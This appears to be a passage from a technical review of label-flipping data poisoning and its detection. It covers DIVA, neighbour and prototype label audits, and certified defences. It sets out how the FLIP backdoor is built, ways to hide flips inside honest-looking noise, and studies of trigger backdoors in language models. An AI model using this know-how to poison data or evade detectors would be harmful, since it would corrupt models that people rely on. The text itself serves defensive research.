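The typical error is the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. DIVA did about as well on the new attacks as on FALFA, so it carries over to some attacks it was not trained on. But its errors are larger than the damage it is supposed to detect. They also varied by dataset, from 6 to 25 points.

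The regression may have learned little. On clean data, the ten datasets had test accuracies between 65.8% and 100%, with an average of 87%. Guessing 87% every time would give a typical error of 11 points. Comparing this with DIVA's error is crude, because DIVA had to predict accuracies that noise and attacks had lowered by varying amounts.

With errors this large, a threshold of 4.5 points would not reliably separate clean datasets from attacked ones. If DIVA's errors on clean datasets followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, it would flag about a third of those datasets. If the standard deviation were 12 points for attacked datasets, it would flag about 60% of those with a true gap of 7.6 points. Limiting false alarms to 2% would mean raising the threshold to about 20 points, and DIVA would then catch only one in seven of these attacks.

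The AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned dataset a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. It does not depend on the choice of threshold, and a value of 0.5 is chance. On the real datasets, DIVA's AUROC was 0.76 for FALFA, 0.78 for ALFA and 0.60 for PoisSVM. The value for PoisSVM is low partly because the attack is weak. At a 10% rate, it lowered accuracy by less than two points on seven of the ten datasets. DIVA's output therefore carries some information about attacks, but a separate test is needed to show whether it can distinguish an attack from honest noise.

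### Random noise against an attack of the same size

Chang and colleagues ran that test on synthetic data. They generated 50 datasets, added random label noise at rates from 0% to 40%, and then attacked each version at rates from 5% to 40%. They set one threshold so that DIVA correctly passed 98% of the datasets with no noise and no attack, and used it for every other combination of noise and attack rates.

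For comparison, they adapted a label-cleaning method by Paudice and colleagues, which relabels examples to match their nearest neighbours. Their version counts how many labels the method changes and flags the dataset if the count is too high. The next table compares datasets with only random noise to datasets with only an attack, at the same rate.

| Rate of noise or poisoning | DIVA flags noise | DIVA flags attack | Neighbour method flags noise | Neighbour method flags attack |
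|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 12% | 4% | 14% |
| 10% | 12% | 28% | 6% | 30% |
| 20% | 28% | 52% | 12% | 48% |
| 30% | 46% | 64% | 32% | 40% |
| 40% | 50% | 66% | 54% | 32% |

DIVA flagged poisoned datasets more often than noisy ones at every rate, but the results for the two overlapped heavily. A dataset with 20% noise was as likely to be flagged as one with a 10% attack. DIVA flagged half of the datasets with 40% noise and no attack. Each flagging rate comes from 50 datasets, so its standard error can be as high as 7 percentage points.

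The neighbour method separated noise from attacks at least as well as DIVA at rates up to 20%, although Chang and colleagues conclude that it cannot distinguish them. It also did better in some mixed cases. Among datasets with 20% random noise, it flagged 12% of those without an attack and 60% of those with a 10% attack, while DIVA flagged 28% and 52%. DIVA does better at high poisoning rates, where the neighbour method gets worse as the attack grows, because relabelling each example to match its neighbours changes few labels when an attacker has flipped most of those in a region.

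The false alarms would make DIVA's results hard to use. Suppose the bank screens 1,000 datasets with 20% honest noise, and attackers have flipped a further 10% of the labels in 100 of them. DIVA would flag 52 of the 100 attacked datasets and 252 of the other 900, so only 17% of its alarms would be genuine. Without the honest noise, it would flag 28 attacked datasets and 18 others, and 61% of its alarms would be genuine.

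According to the formula for the gap, false alarms should have become rarer as noise increased. The regression may partly explain why they did not. Random and optimised flips both raise many complexity measures, but optimised flips reduce test accuracy far more. A single linear formula that cannot fully separate the two will predict too low an accuracy for noisy datasets, which makes the gap look too large. The gap would also increase if classifiers fitted their noisy training labels and Chang and colleagues measured observed accuracy on those labels.

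They attribute the rise to noisy datasets being harder to classify while the threshold stays the same. A user could raise the threshold for noisy data, but would first need to know the noise rate, and an attack may make an estimate from suspect labels wrong.

Datasets that are naturally hard to classify cause a similar problem. Chang and colleagues divided another set of synthetic datasets into easy, normal and hard ones by the test accuracy of a curved SVM, and chose a threshold suited to the normal ones. DIVA then wrongly flagged 28% of the clean hard datasets and missed every easy dataset in which an attacker had flipped 10% of the labels. The neighbour method wrongly flagged 62% of the clean hard datasets.

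The failure on easy datasets comes mainly from the threshold. DIVA's AUROC was 0.94 for easy datasets, 0.81 for normal ones and 0.78 for hard ones, so a lower threshold would have caught many more attacks on easy data. But an attack makes an easy dataset look harder, so the bank can't safely choose the threshold by looking at the suspect file.

### Attacks that DIVA would miss

Chang and colleagues call DIVA "fully-agnostic", meaning that it works for any dataset, type of data, model or attack. They tested it on two-class datasets with numerical features, against attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, and acknowledge that other kinds of poisoning need further tests. However, the method assumes that every attacker wants to reduce overall performance, which more tests can't change.

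Backdoors do not fit it. With FLIP, the label-only backdoor described earlier, Jha and colleagues changed 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and made the trigger work 99.4% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell by only 1.8 points. Even a perfect prediction of that accuracy would probably leave a gap well below 4.5 points. Chang and colleagues treat high training and test accuracy together as a sign that there was no attack or that it failed, so by their standard FLIP would count as a failure.

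Dahme's attack on truck recordings would pass for the same reason, because misclassifying every truck recording could lower overall accuracy by at most 2.7 points. DIVA predicts only overall accuracy, so it can't compare accuracy class by class.

An attacker who does want to lower overall accuracy could hide the attack by also flipping labels at random. In the earlier example, FALFA left an observed accuracy of 90% and a test accuracy of 82.4%. If the attacker flips another 5% of the labels at random and the classifier ignores them, the observed accuracy falls to 86% and the test accuracy does not change. The gap is now 3.6 points, below the 4.3-point threshold, so the dataset passes. The attacker has to change more labels, and a check of random files would find the errors more easily, but DIVA would miss the attack even with exact predictions. Accidental noise already in the dataset could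 hide the attack in the same way, without any extra flips.

### Batch detectors and comparisons with an older dataset

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of DIVA, but other researchers have built related detectors. *Data complexity-based batch sanitization method against poison in distributed learning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) trains a detector on complexity measures to find poisoned batches. The detector is designed for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data, and it checks the data before each device starts training. Checking batches is faster than scoring every example.

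Small batches also make the measures less precise. The standard error of N3, the share of examples whose nearest neighbour has a different label, can be 5 percentage points in a batch of 100. Wang and colleagues say their method is not specific to one attack, but they also say retraining can adapt it to new ones, which suggests that its coverage depends on the attacks in its training data. Like DIVA, it targets attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy.

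A trusted earlier version of the dataset makes the problem easier. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) uses a Conformal Separability Test to check whether someone has poisoned a data source that used to be clean. The test relies on conformal prediction, a method that gives each input a set of plausible labels at a chosen confidence level. An effective attack has to change which label a model favours for some input, so the test looks for inputs whose label sets under the clean data and the new data have no label in common. For example, the clean data might support only "bad risk" for an applicant, while the new data support only "good risk".

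Esfandiari and colleagues prove that their test can detect effective attacks better than guessing, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power, though its error rate could still be high. In experiments on GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs, the test missed 1.2% more poison than the best earlier method, but its false-alarm rate was 0.4% lower. On CIFAR, it did slightly better than that method on both measures.

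A test of this kind might handle symmetric noise better than DIVA does. Symmetric noise below the usual limit leaves the true label the most common one for any kind of applicant, so with enough data the noise should make the sets larger without separating them. The test could also catch a narrow attack, because it uses individual inputs instead of overall accuracy. Esfandiari and colleagues concentrate on attacks that add a trigger to some training inputs and change their labels, so the defender has examples of the trigger to test. FLIP doesn't change the training images, so a defender who tested only those images might never try an input that sets off the backdoor.

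The comparison still does not show who caused a change. If the bank adopted the bad rule for self-employed applicants after it saved the trusted file, the favoured label for those applicants would switch just as it would after the loan applicant's attack. A recession that changed which applicants are good risks might also set off the test.

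## Do label audits still work when the flips are chosen?

Once the owner of a dataset knows it is poisoned, they still have to find which labels to remove. A label audit scores each training example by how likely its label is to be wrong, and the owner then deletes or rechecks the examples with the highest scores. Researchers have mostly tested audits on random flips and human mistakes. Flips chosen by an attacker are a harder test, because the attack may still succeed if the audit misses a few hundred of them.

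### How FLIP plants a backdoor with labels alone

Most backdoor attacks change images and labels together. To make a network classify trucks with a trigger pattern as deer, the attacker adds the trigger to some training photographs of trucks and labels them "deer". FLIP gets the same result by changing only labels, which are all that a crowd worker controls. Jha and colleagues carry out the attack in three steps:

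1. Train an "expert" network on images that do carry the trigger, and save its parameters at many points during training.
2. Search for labels that make the unaltered images have the same effect. Starting from a saved point, take one training step on the expert's images and another on the same images without the trigger and with trial labels. Adjust the trial labels to bring the two resulting networks closer together. At this stage, a label can be a mixture, such as 70% truck and 30% deer.
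3. Score each image by its strongest wrong class minus its true class. Flip the labels of the highest-scoring images to that wrong class.

The victim trains only on ordinary photographs, but the wrong labels push the network towards the parameters it would have reached if trained on images containing the trigger. In most of the tests, the trigger is a faint wave pattern across the whole image. The table shows how often the trigger worked on a small network, ResNet-32, trained on CIFAR-10. For comparison, the last row gives the result of relabelling random images of the attacked class.

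| Number of flips | 150 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP | 12% | 55% | 87% | 99% | 99.8% | not tested |
| Random images of the attacked class | not tested | not tested | 8% | 16% | 23% | 95% |

The attacker does not need to know which network the victim will train. Labels designed for ResNet-32 worked 98% of the time on the larger ResNet-18. Access to the training images matters more. Flipping 1,500 labels worked 22% of the time when the attacker had 20% of the images, and 92% of the time when the attacker had 60%.

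Someone who checks one of these flips sees an unaltered image of a truck labelled "deer", which could easily be a worker's mistake. Investigators have to count many wrong labels together to see that FLIP's flips are concentrated in a few classes.

### Two ways to score a label

Dey and Islam tested whether audits find these flips and whether deleting the suspect examples removes the backdoor. They flipped 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels (3%) in four separate attacks. The attacks made a network classify trucks as deer, dogs as cats, cats as dogs, or automobiles as trucks. Every audit compared images by their features, the numbers a network computes for each image.

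Neighbour disagreement is the share of an image's 20 nearest neighbours whose recorded label differs from its own. Suppose an image of a dog is mislabelled "cat", and its neighbours include 14 labelled "dog", five labelled "cat" and one labelled "deer". Fifteen of the 20 labels differ from "cat", so the image scores 0.75. An audit that deletes every image scoring above 0.5 would remove it.

The prototype score compares an image with the average features of each class, calculated from the recorded labels:

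prototype score = highest similarity to any class average − similarity to the average of the recorded class

Suppose each image has only two features, scaled so that every list has length one. The mislabelled dog is at (0.80, 0.60), the "dog" average is at (0.96, 0.28) and the "cat" average is at (0.28, 0.96). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the similarity:

- to the "dog" average, 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.60 × 0.28 = 0.936
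- to the "cat" average, 0.80 × 0.28 + 0.60 × 0.96 = 0.80

The score is 0.936 − 0.80 = 0.136. With the correct label, it would be zero, because the recorded class would also have the closest average.

Dey and Islam also tested a variant of each score. The neighbour margin uses how similar the neighbours are as well as how many disagree. The trimmed prototype drops the 20% of images furthest from each class average and then recalculates the average. Trimming helps because the flips distort the averages. In the dog-to-cat attack, for example, about 23% of the images labelled "cat" are not cats.

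### Why fitting the wrong labels hides them

Each of the four scores was run on four sets of features. Two sets came from the small and large versions of DINOv2, a public network that learned from images without labels. Both versions were "frozen", meaning they were not trained further on the suspect data. The other two sets came from ResNet-32 networks, one trained on the poisoned labels and the other on the correct labels.

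On dog-to-cat, neighbour disagreement had an AUROC of 0.546 with the poisoned network's features, barely better than chance. It reached 0.967 with features from the small DINOv2 and 0.995 with features from the network trained on correct labels.

Fitting has the same effect here as it can have on N3. The poisoned network moves a mislabelled dog among the cats, where its false label no longer looks wrong. The score of 0.995 shows that the network's design is not the cause, but that score is only a control, because a defender with correct labels would not need an audit.

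AUROC makes these audits look better than they are, because correct labels greatly outnumber flips. At an AUROC of 0.967, the average flip has about 1,600 correct labels ranked above it, which is more than the total number of flips. Average precision is stricter. It measures the share of flips among all labels from the top of the ranking down to each flip, then averages those shares. A random ranking would score about 0.03 here. The table gives truck-to-deer first and dog-to-cat second.

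| Score | Poisoned network | Small DINOv2 | Large DINOv2 | Network trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.97 / 0.86 |
| Neighbour margin | 0.25 / 0.05 | 0.63 / 0.42 | 0.75 / 0.59 | 0.97 / 0.88 |
| Prototype | 0.22 / 0.04 | 0.97 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Trimmed prototype | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.98 / 0.73 | 0.99 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

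Dey and Islam conclude that the features matter and the choice of score does not. No score did well on the poisoned network's features, which is good evidence that features matter. But the choice of score can matter too, since switching from neighbour disagreement to the trimmed prototype doubled the average precision on dog-to-cat with the small DINOv2.

The poisoned network's features also help methods that ignore labels and look for an unusual group within a class. Activation clustering, which splits each class into two groups, had an AUROC of 0.903 within the "cat" class on the poisoned network's features but only 0.122 on DINOv2's. Dey and Islam explain that the poisoned network, unlike DINOv2, has learned the trigger, which makes the flips stand out as a group.

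### The same audits on honest mistakes

Unintentional label errors also become harder to detect once a network has fitted them. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image networks on human and random label errors until the networks reproduced nearly all of them. The table compares the AUROCs from that study with Dey and Islam's for dog-to-cat flips. Confident learning uses cross-validated predictions, so it does not depend on the fitted network.

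| Source of wrong labels | Share wrong | Neighbours, fitted network | Loss, fitted network | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP, dog to cat | 3% | 0.546 | 0.757 | 0.959 |
| One human label per image | 5% | 0.562 | 0.830 | 0.981 |
| Majority of three human labels | 8% | 0.623 | 0.880 | 0.989 |
| Symmetric noise | 20% | 0.898 | 0.929 | 0.998 |

The two papers use different networks and numbers of neighbours, so small differences between their results mean little. But the neighbour audit did almost as badly on 5% human error as on FLIP, so an audit that finds nothing on a fitted network is not a sign of an attack. Symmetric noise was much easier to find. Its higher rate doesn't explain this, because the neighbour audit reached only 0.758 even when human error made 39% of the labels wrong.

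A likelier reason is that symmetric errors give similar images different wrong labels, while human errors and FLIP's flips often give them the same wrong label. At 20% symmetric noise, only about 2% of dogs would be labelled "cat", compared with 28% in the dog-to-cat attack. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) found that more of the human errors than the synthetic ones in CIFAR-10 were learnable without memorisation, meaning that the network would predict the wrong label even without training on that example. Confident learning would tend to accept such labels as correct.

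Features that have not fitted the label errors help an audit find both honest mistakes and FLIP's flips. In Li and colleagues' test, the neighbour audit had an AUROC of 0.97 after two passes through the data, before the network had fitted the 5% human errors. This was about the same as on FLIP with frozen features. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021), the paper behind SimiFeat, reports that its neighbour audit beat methods trained on the noisy labels by around 20% on human errors in CIFAR-10.

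False alarms are a problem for both kinds of error when few labels are wrong. In *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets*, Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2026) ran SimiFeat on CIFAR-10 with 1% to 40% artificial noise. Its F1 score, which is high only if the audit finds most wrong labels and raises few false alarms, was 0.91 at 40% symmetric noise. At low noise rates, the audit did poorly with all five feature networks because it overestimated the number of wrong labels.

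Dey and Islam's neighbour audit scored an F1 of 0.61 on truck-to-deer flips. It flagged about 1,600 correct labels, so catching every flip would have raised the score only to 0.65. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the low share of wrong labels, not from the attacker's choices. On dog-to-cat flips, the score was 0.48 because the audit also missed about a third of them.

A network that has fitted wrong labels still keeps some trace of them. Li and colleagues measured which of the network's parameters each example would change most, first with its recorded label and then with the most plausible alternative. They flagged the example if it looked more typical of its class with the alternative label. This audit had an AUROC of 0.900 on labels with 5% human error and 0.965 on labels with 39%. They did not test it on attacks. FLIP chooses labels to imitate the parameter changes that a trigger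 causes, so the audit might do worse against it.

### Deleting the suspects and training again

Dey and Islam deleted the images with the highest trimmed prototype scores on the small DINOv2 features, then trained a new ResNet-32. They deleted as many images as had a neighbour disagreement above 0.5, a count that a defender can calculate without knowing how many labels were flipped. Attack success is the share of test images with the trigger that the network assigns to the attacker's class. The figures are averages over three training runs.

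| Attack | Attack success before deletion | Attack success after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Automobile to truck | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 94.7% | 24.3% |

On truck-to-deer, the audit removed the backdoor by deleting 2,981 images, about 6% of the data. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 89.5% to 92.2%, close to the 92.6% of a network trained on correct labels. On dog-to-cat, the network still classified 24.3% of dogs with the trigger as cats after the audit. Even a network trained on correct labels did this for 6.1% of them, so the backdoor accounts for the remaining 18.2 percentage points.

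SPECTRE, the defence that Jha and colleagues recommend, removes a fixed share of every class. It also reduced the success of the truck-to-deer attack to 1.0%, but it deleted 10,000 images. It deleted the same number for the dog-to-cat attack, which still succeeded 51.3% of the time.

Dey and Islam then gave every audit the same number of deletions, so that only the choice of images differed. On dog-to-cat, where each audit deleted 2,728 images, the results were:

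| Audit | AUROC | Average precision | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.35 | 53.6% |
| Neighbour margin | 0.971 | 0.42 | 56.9% |
| Prototype | 0.951 | 0.67 | 23.0% |
| Trimmed prototype | 0.951 | 0.73 | 25.7% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.35 | 67.3% |

Anyone choosing an audit by AUROC would pick confident learning over either prototype audit and end up with a network on which the trigger works more than twice as often. The prototype audits rank most flips near the top but leave some far down. About 92% of all images have a prototype score of exactly zero, and these can include a dog whose label was flipped to cat and that looks like one. Those few flips lower the AUROC a lot, but they matter less to a defender who deletes only the top 5% or 6% of the ranking.

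Dey and Islam conclude more broadly that detection scores do not predict protection. Average precision did better than they suggest, since it correctly separated the two prototype audits from the other three on dog-to-cat, and the differences between those two are about as large as the variation between training runs. But it failed on truck-to-deer, where neighbour disagreement scored 0.61 and confident learning 0.58, yet the attack still succeeded 8.6% of the time after the first audit and 51.3% after the second. The safest test of an audit is therefore to retrain the network and measure how often the attack succeeds. Only a researcher who knows the trigger can do that, so a defender has to rely on other people's experiments.

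### Why a backdoor survives when most flips are gone

Audits with similar detection rates can leave behind errors that do very different amounts of harm. In Li and colleagues' test with 5% human error, confident learning removed about 66% of the wrong labels, leaving about 1.8% of the remaining labels wrong, and accuracy rose from 96.6% to 97.6%. In the dog-to-cat attack, neighbour disagreement removed 68% of the flips. About 1.0% of the remaining labels were flips, but the trigger still worked 53.6% of the time.

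Random errors mostly push the network in different directions, so removing two thirds of them removes most of the damage. Human errors can push the network in the same direction, but nobody has chosen them to support a trigger.

An attacker using FLIP can also start with more flips than the backdoor needs. Removing 68% of 1,500 flips still leaves about 485. In Jha and colleagues' truck-to-deer experiments, the backdoor succeeded 87% of the time with 500 flips, 55% with 300 and 12% with 150. The defender therefore has to reduce the number of flips to around 150 or fewer, however many the attacker started with. On truck-to-deer, neighbour disagreement caught 91.3% of the flips and left about 130. The trigger then worked 8.6% of the time, close to the result with 150 flips.

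This comparison is rough, because the flips that survive an audit are not the ones an attacker limited to fewer flips would have picked. But it shows why a high detection rate can be misleading. An attacker who can make 5,000 flips could lose 90% of them and still have 500 left.

### Counting the flips that would pass unnoticed

Dey and Islam predicted where the audit would work from their counts of images that could pass as another class, meaning images whose neighbour disagreement would be 0.5 or less after the flip. The count was zero for truck-to-deer, where the audit removed the backdoor completely. It was 72 for automobile-to-truck, 82 for cat-to-dog and 265 for dog-to-cat, and in all three cases about a quarter of the attack survived.

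The size of the count did not matter once it was above zero, even though 265 is almost four times 72. One reason may be that the count assumes every neighbour has its correct label. About 485 flips escaped neighbour disagreement on dog-to-cat, far more than 265. Some were probably on images of other classes, and others could have escaped because their neighbours' labels had been flipped too. An attacker who knows which audit the defender uses can weaken it further by choosing flips that score low.

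The evidence for a link between a count of zero and complete removal comes from only one of the 29 zero-count pairs. Trucks and deer also look much less alike than the classes in the other three attacks, so the same prediction could have been made from any measure of visual similarity. Testing more of the 29 pairs would be an easy way to check the link. Calculating the count requires the correct labels, so it is a research tool.

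The study also covers only one dataset, one network design and one attack budget, with three training runs for the main results. A second trigger, a small patch in one corner, worked only 32% of the time in Dey and Islam's tests, so they draw no conclusions about defending against it. Jha and colleagues reported 99.9%, but they had placed the patch in all four corners.

The biggest uncertainty is whether frozen features would work as well on other kinds of data. DINOv2 groups CIFAR-10 images so well that copying the labels of nearby images classifies 96.3% of them correctly, but it might do much worse on medical scans or industrial images. When Chen and colleagues tested SimiFeat on aerial photographs with 20% symmetric noise, it flagged 98.9% of the wrong labels but also 28.2% of the correct ones. Dey and Islam's neighbour audit flagged only about 3% of the correct labels on CIFAR-10, though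 with different features and less noise.

The bank has no public network trained on loan files, but it can compare applicants by their original entries, such as income and debts, which do not change to fit the labels. This would help it find scattered errors, but it could still miss the self-employed applicant's cluster of 50 files, as with N3.

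## Can the two be told apart in principle?

Better features and more data would fix some of these failures, but they don't help when an attack is smaller than the chance variation in honest errors, or when the attacker copies the pattern of those errors. Some tests would also take too long to run, however good the data are. The owner of a model can still get guarantees about its predictions without finding out whether anyone attacked the data.

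### Small attacks disappear in the total

Suppose honest errors flip each of 50,000 labels with probability 5%. They produce 2,500 wrong labels on average, with a standard deviation of √(50,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 49. If an attacker then flips 25 more, the expected total rises by only half a standard deviation. Suppose an auditor knows the 5% rate exactly, counts every wrong label, and flags any total above about 2,580, a level that honest errors alone exceed one time in 20. The auditor would detect this attack 13% of the time.

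The same alarm catches 95% of attacks that add about 160 flips, or 0.32% of the labels. With 5 million labels, the same detection rate takes about 1,600 flips, but these are only 0.03% of the labels. Real estimates of the noise rate are much less precise than this auditor's. With 50,000 labels, an error of one percentage point is 500 labels, enough for FLIP to plant a backdoor that usually works.

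If the 25 deliberate flips all fell in one pair of classes, an auditor could still detect them by counting flips separately for each pair, but only if the auditor knew how many accidental errors to expect in that pair.

### How few flips can change a prediction

Whether a few flipped labels do any harm depends on the target. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* considers an attacker who can change only labels and knows only that the victim will train a linear classifier. It defines robustness as the smallest number of labels the attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and assigns one chosen test point to the class the attacker wants. This equals the smallest number of original labels that a linear boundary can disagree with while putting the test point on the attacker's side.

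The paper proves that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly for every large dataset. Its tool calculates a range instead:

- For the lower bound, it splits the training set into small parts, solves each part exactly and adds up the results. A boundary that works for the whole set also works for every part, so the true number can't be smaller than this sum.
- For the upper bound, it adds the test point to the training data with the wanted label, in so many copies that they outnumber the real examples. It then trains a classifier and counts the original labels that the classifier gets wrong.

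In a set of handwritten zeros and fours, changing two labels was enough for a linear classifier to fit the data and classify a particular zero as a four. The next table gives averages over all test points for five of the 15 datasets. The chance-variation column, added for comparison, gives the standard deviation of the number of wrong labels under 5% random noise. The last column shows how often a new classifier trained on the changed labels assigned the test point to the intended class.

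| Dataset | Training labels | Upper bound on flips needed | Chance variation | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (0 or 4) | 1,404 | 11 (0.8%) | 8 | 17% |
| Letters (D or O) | 1,335 | 38 (2.9%) | 8 | 55% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 2,542 (3.2%) | 62 | 33% |
| Clothing images | 10,800 | 1,390 (12.9%) | 23 | 98% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 3,548 (31.7%) | 23 | 93% |

Only the digit attacks were small enough on average to go unnoticed in the total, and they usually failed. The measure shows that a suitable classifier exists, but the victim's training method may produce a different one that fits the labels about as well. An attacker who can choose his target would look for targets for which a small attack works.

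The high figure for loans doesn't show that loan data are safe, because the definition counts every label the boundary fails to fit, including those that any linear classifier would get wrong even without an attack. The average lower bound for the loan data was only 111, so the true number could be far below 3,548.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

Larger datasets can hide more flips, so it matters whether an attack needs a fixed number of bad examples or a fixed share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied this for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave larger models proportionally more text. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

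Training on 250 poisoned documents was enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

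The same may not be true of label flips, because these attacks insert text instead of flipping labels. Ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them does not contradict the poisoned ones. But correctly labelled trucks do contradict a truck labelled "deer", and a larger dataset contains more of them. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's attack on the curved SVM also needed more flips as the training set grew. If a fixed number of flips were enough, attacks would be easy to hide in large datasets. Among 5 million labels with 5% random noise, 250 extra flips would be only half a standard deviation of the number of random errors.

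Even for language models, the result may not be general. In fine-tuning experiments, *SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned a backdoor, but in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) their share of the data mattered. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones can even strengthen the effect.

### Copying honest mistakes

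An attacker can hide a much larger attack by copying honest errors. If he chooses his flips with the same random process that produces honest mistakes, every possible set of wrong labels is exactly as likely under the attack as without it, so a test that flags 1% of honest datasets will also flag 1% of attacked ones. An imperfect copy can work too. If the total variation distance between the two processes is 0.03, no test can flag attacked datasets at a rate more than 3 percentage points above its rate for honest ones.

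The self-employed loan applicant could take the 125 bad risks most like himself and relabel each one as good with probability 0.4. He would flip about 50 labels, and annotators who found those files confusing would produce the same pattern. But about 60% of the group would keep the correct label, so a classifier with enough data would still treat him as a bad risk. Relabelling all 50 of the nearest files would help him more.

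Some attacks weaken more than others when they are made to imitate random label noise. Jha and colleagues' backdoor lost most of its effect when they drew the same number of flips at random from the attacked class. Dahme's attack on the truck recordings would lose nothing, because he had already drawn its flips at random within one class, as a careless worker might.

An attacker can recover some of the lost effect by drawing several sets of random flips and keeping the most harmful one. If he draws ten sets, a test that flags 1% of datasets with random label noise will catch him at most 10% of the time, because each set has only a 1% chance of being flagged.

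The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The defender sees only the inputs and the labels. Access logs or the original loan records could expose the attacker however well he imitates honest errors.
- The attacker knows what honest errors look like in this dataset and can change enough labels to copy them.
- The defender doesn't know the honest noise rate precisely. If the file already has 5% symmetric noise and the attacker adds another 3%, the result is symmetric noise of 7.7%. A test of the pattern would pass it, but a bank that knew its clerks' usual error rate could notice the increase.

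The attacker also needs to match only one process that the defender would accept as honest. If the bank accepts that an office might have a bad rule for self-employed applicants, he can relabel all 50 files without weakening his attack.

### What an efficient test can certify

*Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) points out that no one can test directly for random noise. This would require estimating the chance of each label for every possible input, but in the paper's setting the same input never appears twice. The paper tests only the properties that a learner needs to find a good half-space, a linear rule that assigns everything on one side of a flat boundary to one class.

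Their algorithm either rejects the dataset or accepts it and returns a half-space. It must accept with high probability if the inputs follow a standard bell curve in every direction, the true rule is a half-space through the centre, and the labels have Massart noise with a bound below one half. If it accepts, the half-space it returns disagrees with only slightly more of the recorded labels than the best half-space does. This second guarantee holds for any dataset, including one an attacker has altered.

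The algorithm works in four steps:

1. Find a candidate boundary with a learning method that tolerates Massart noise, and check that it disagrees with clearly fewer than half the labels.
2. Consider any rival boundary at an angle θ to the candidate. The two classify inputs differently only in the wedges between them, which should contain a share θ/180° of the data. Check that they do.
3. Check that the labels the candidate gets wrong do not bunch together in any of these wedges.
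4. Accept the dataset if it passes every check.

Suppose the candidate disagrees with 40% of the labels, and the wedges for some rival contain 10% of the examples. If the disagreements don't bunch, examples whose labels favour the rival make up at most about 4% of the data, and the remaining 6% or more favour the candidate. Switching to the rival would therefore add at least about two percentage points of disagreement. The algorithm divides the data into thin slices parallel to the candidate boundary and compares certain averages in each slice with those expected from a bell curve. This avoids trying every rival, which would take exponentially longer as the number of features grew.

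When the algorithm accepts a dataset, it certifies that its classifier is near-optimal for the recorded labels, but an attacker may still have changed those labels. Suppose an attacker starts with perfectly labelled data, tilts the true boundary by 9 degrees, and relabels every example between the old boundary and the new one. This changes 9/180, or 5%, of the labels. The recorded labels now fit the tilted half-space perfectly, so the data meet the algorithm's assumptions with no noise and it has to accept. Its certificate is correct, but the half-space it returns gets about 5% of the true labels wrong.

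A rejection isn't evidence of an attack either. Features such as income rarely follow a bell curve, so the algorithm may reject a loan file even if every label in it is right.

Testing becomes hard when the bound on the noise reaches one half, because the algorithm then has to accept completely random labels. Learning from such labels is trivial, since every classifier is wrong half the time, but the tester must also certify that no half-space does better. Theorists have constructed datasets whose labels look random although some half-space predicts them better than chance. An efficient tester could recognise these datasets, because it would either reject them or return a half-space that beat guessing, and it could do neither with truly random labels, except by chance. Goel and colleagues show that this would contradict the assumed difficulty of "learning with errors", a problem on which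 some modern cryptography depends. If that assumption is correct, data can contain a pattern that no efficient test can detect.

### Predictions that survive a limited number of flips

For many purposes, it is enough to know that the attacker's flips didn't change a prediction. A certificate guarantees this for one input if the attacker flipped no more than a stated number of labels. Honest errors don't count towards that number, because the comparison is with the same data without the attacker's flips. The bank therefore doesn't have to separate the two kinds of error, but it does need an upper limit on how many labels the attacker could have flipped. For example, a worker who labelled only 200 files and had no access to the rest can't have flipped more than 200 labels.

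Randomised smoothing obtains certificates by adding more noise. It trains classifiers on many copies of the data, each with its own random flips, and takes a majority vote. Suppose each label in a copy has a 0.4 chance of being flipped. Changing one label in the original file then makes any particular set of noisy labels at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely. If 5% of the classifiers call an applicant a bad risk, an attacker who flips five labels can raise that share to at most 5% × 1.5⁵ = 38%, so the verdict is still "good", apart from sampling error in the vote.

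Partitioned training, introduced in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), instead divides the data into separate parts. The version for label flips assigns examples to parts without looking at their labels, trains one classifier on each part, and takes a vote. A flipped label can affect only one classifier. In the worst case it moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two, so

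certified flips = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up)/2, rounded down

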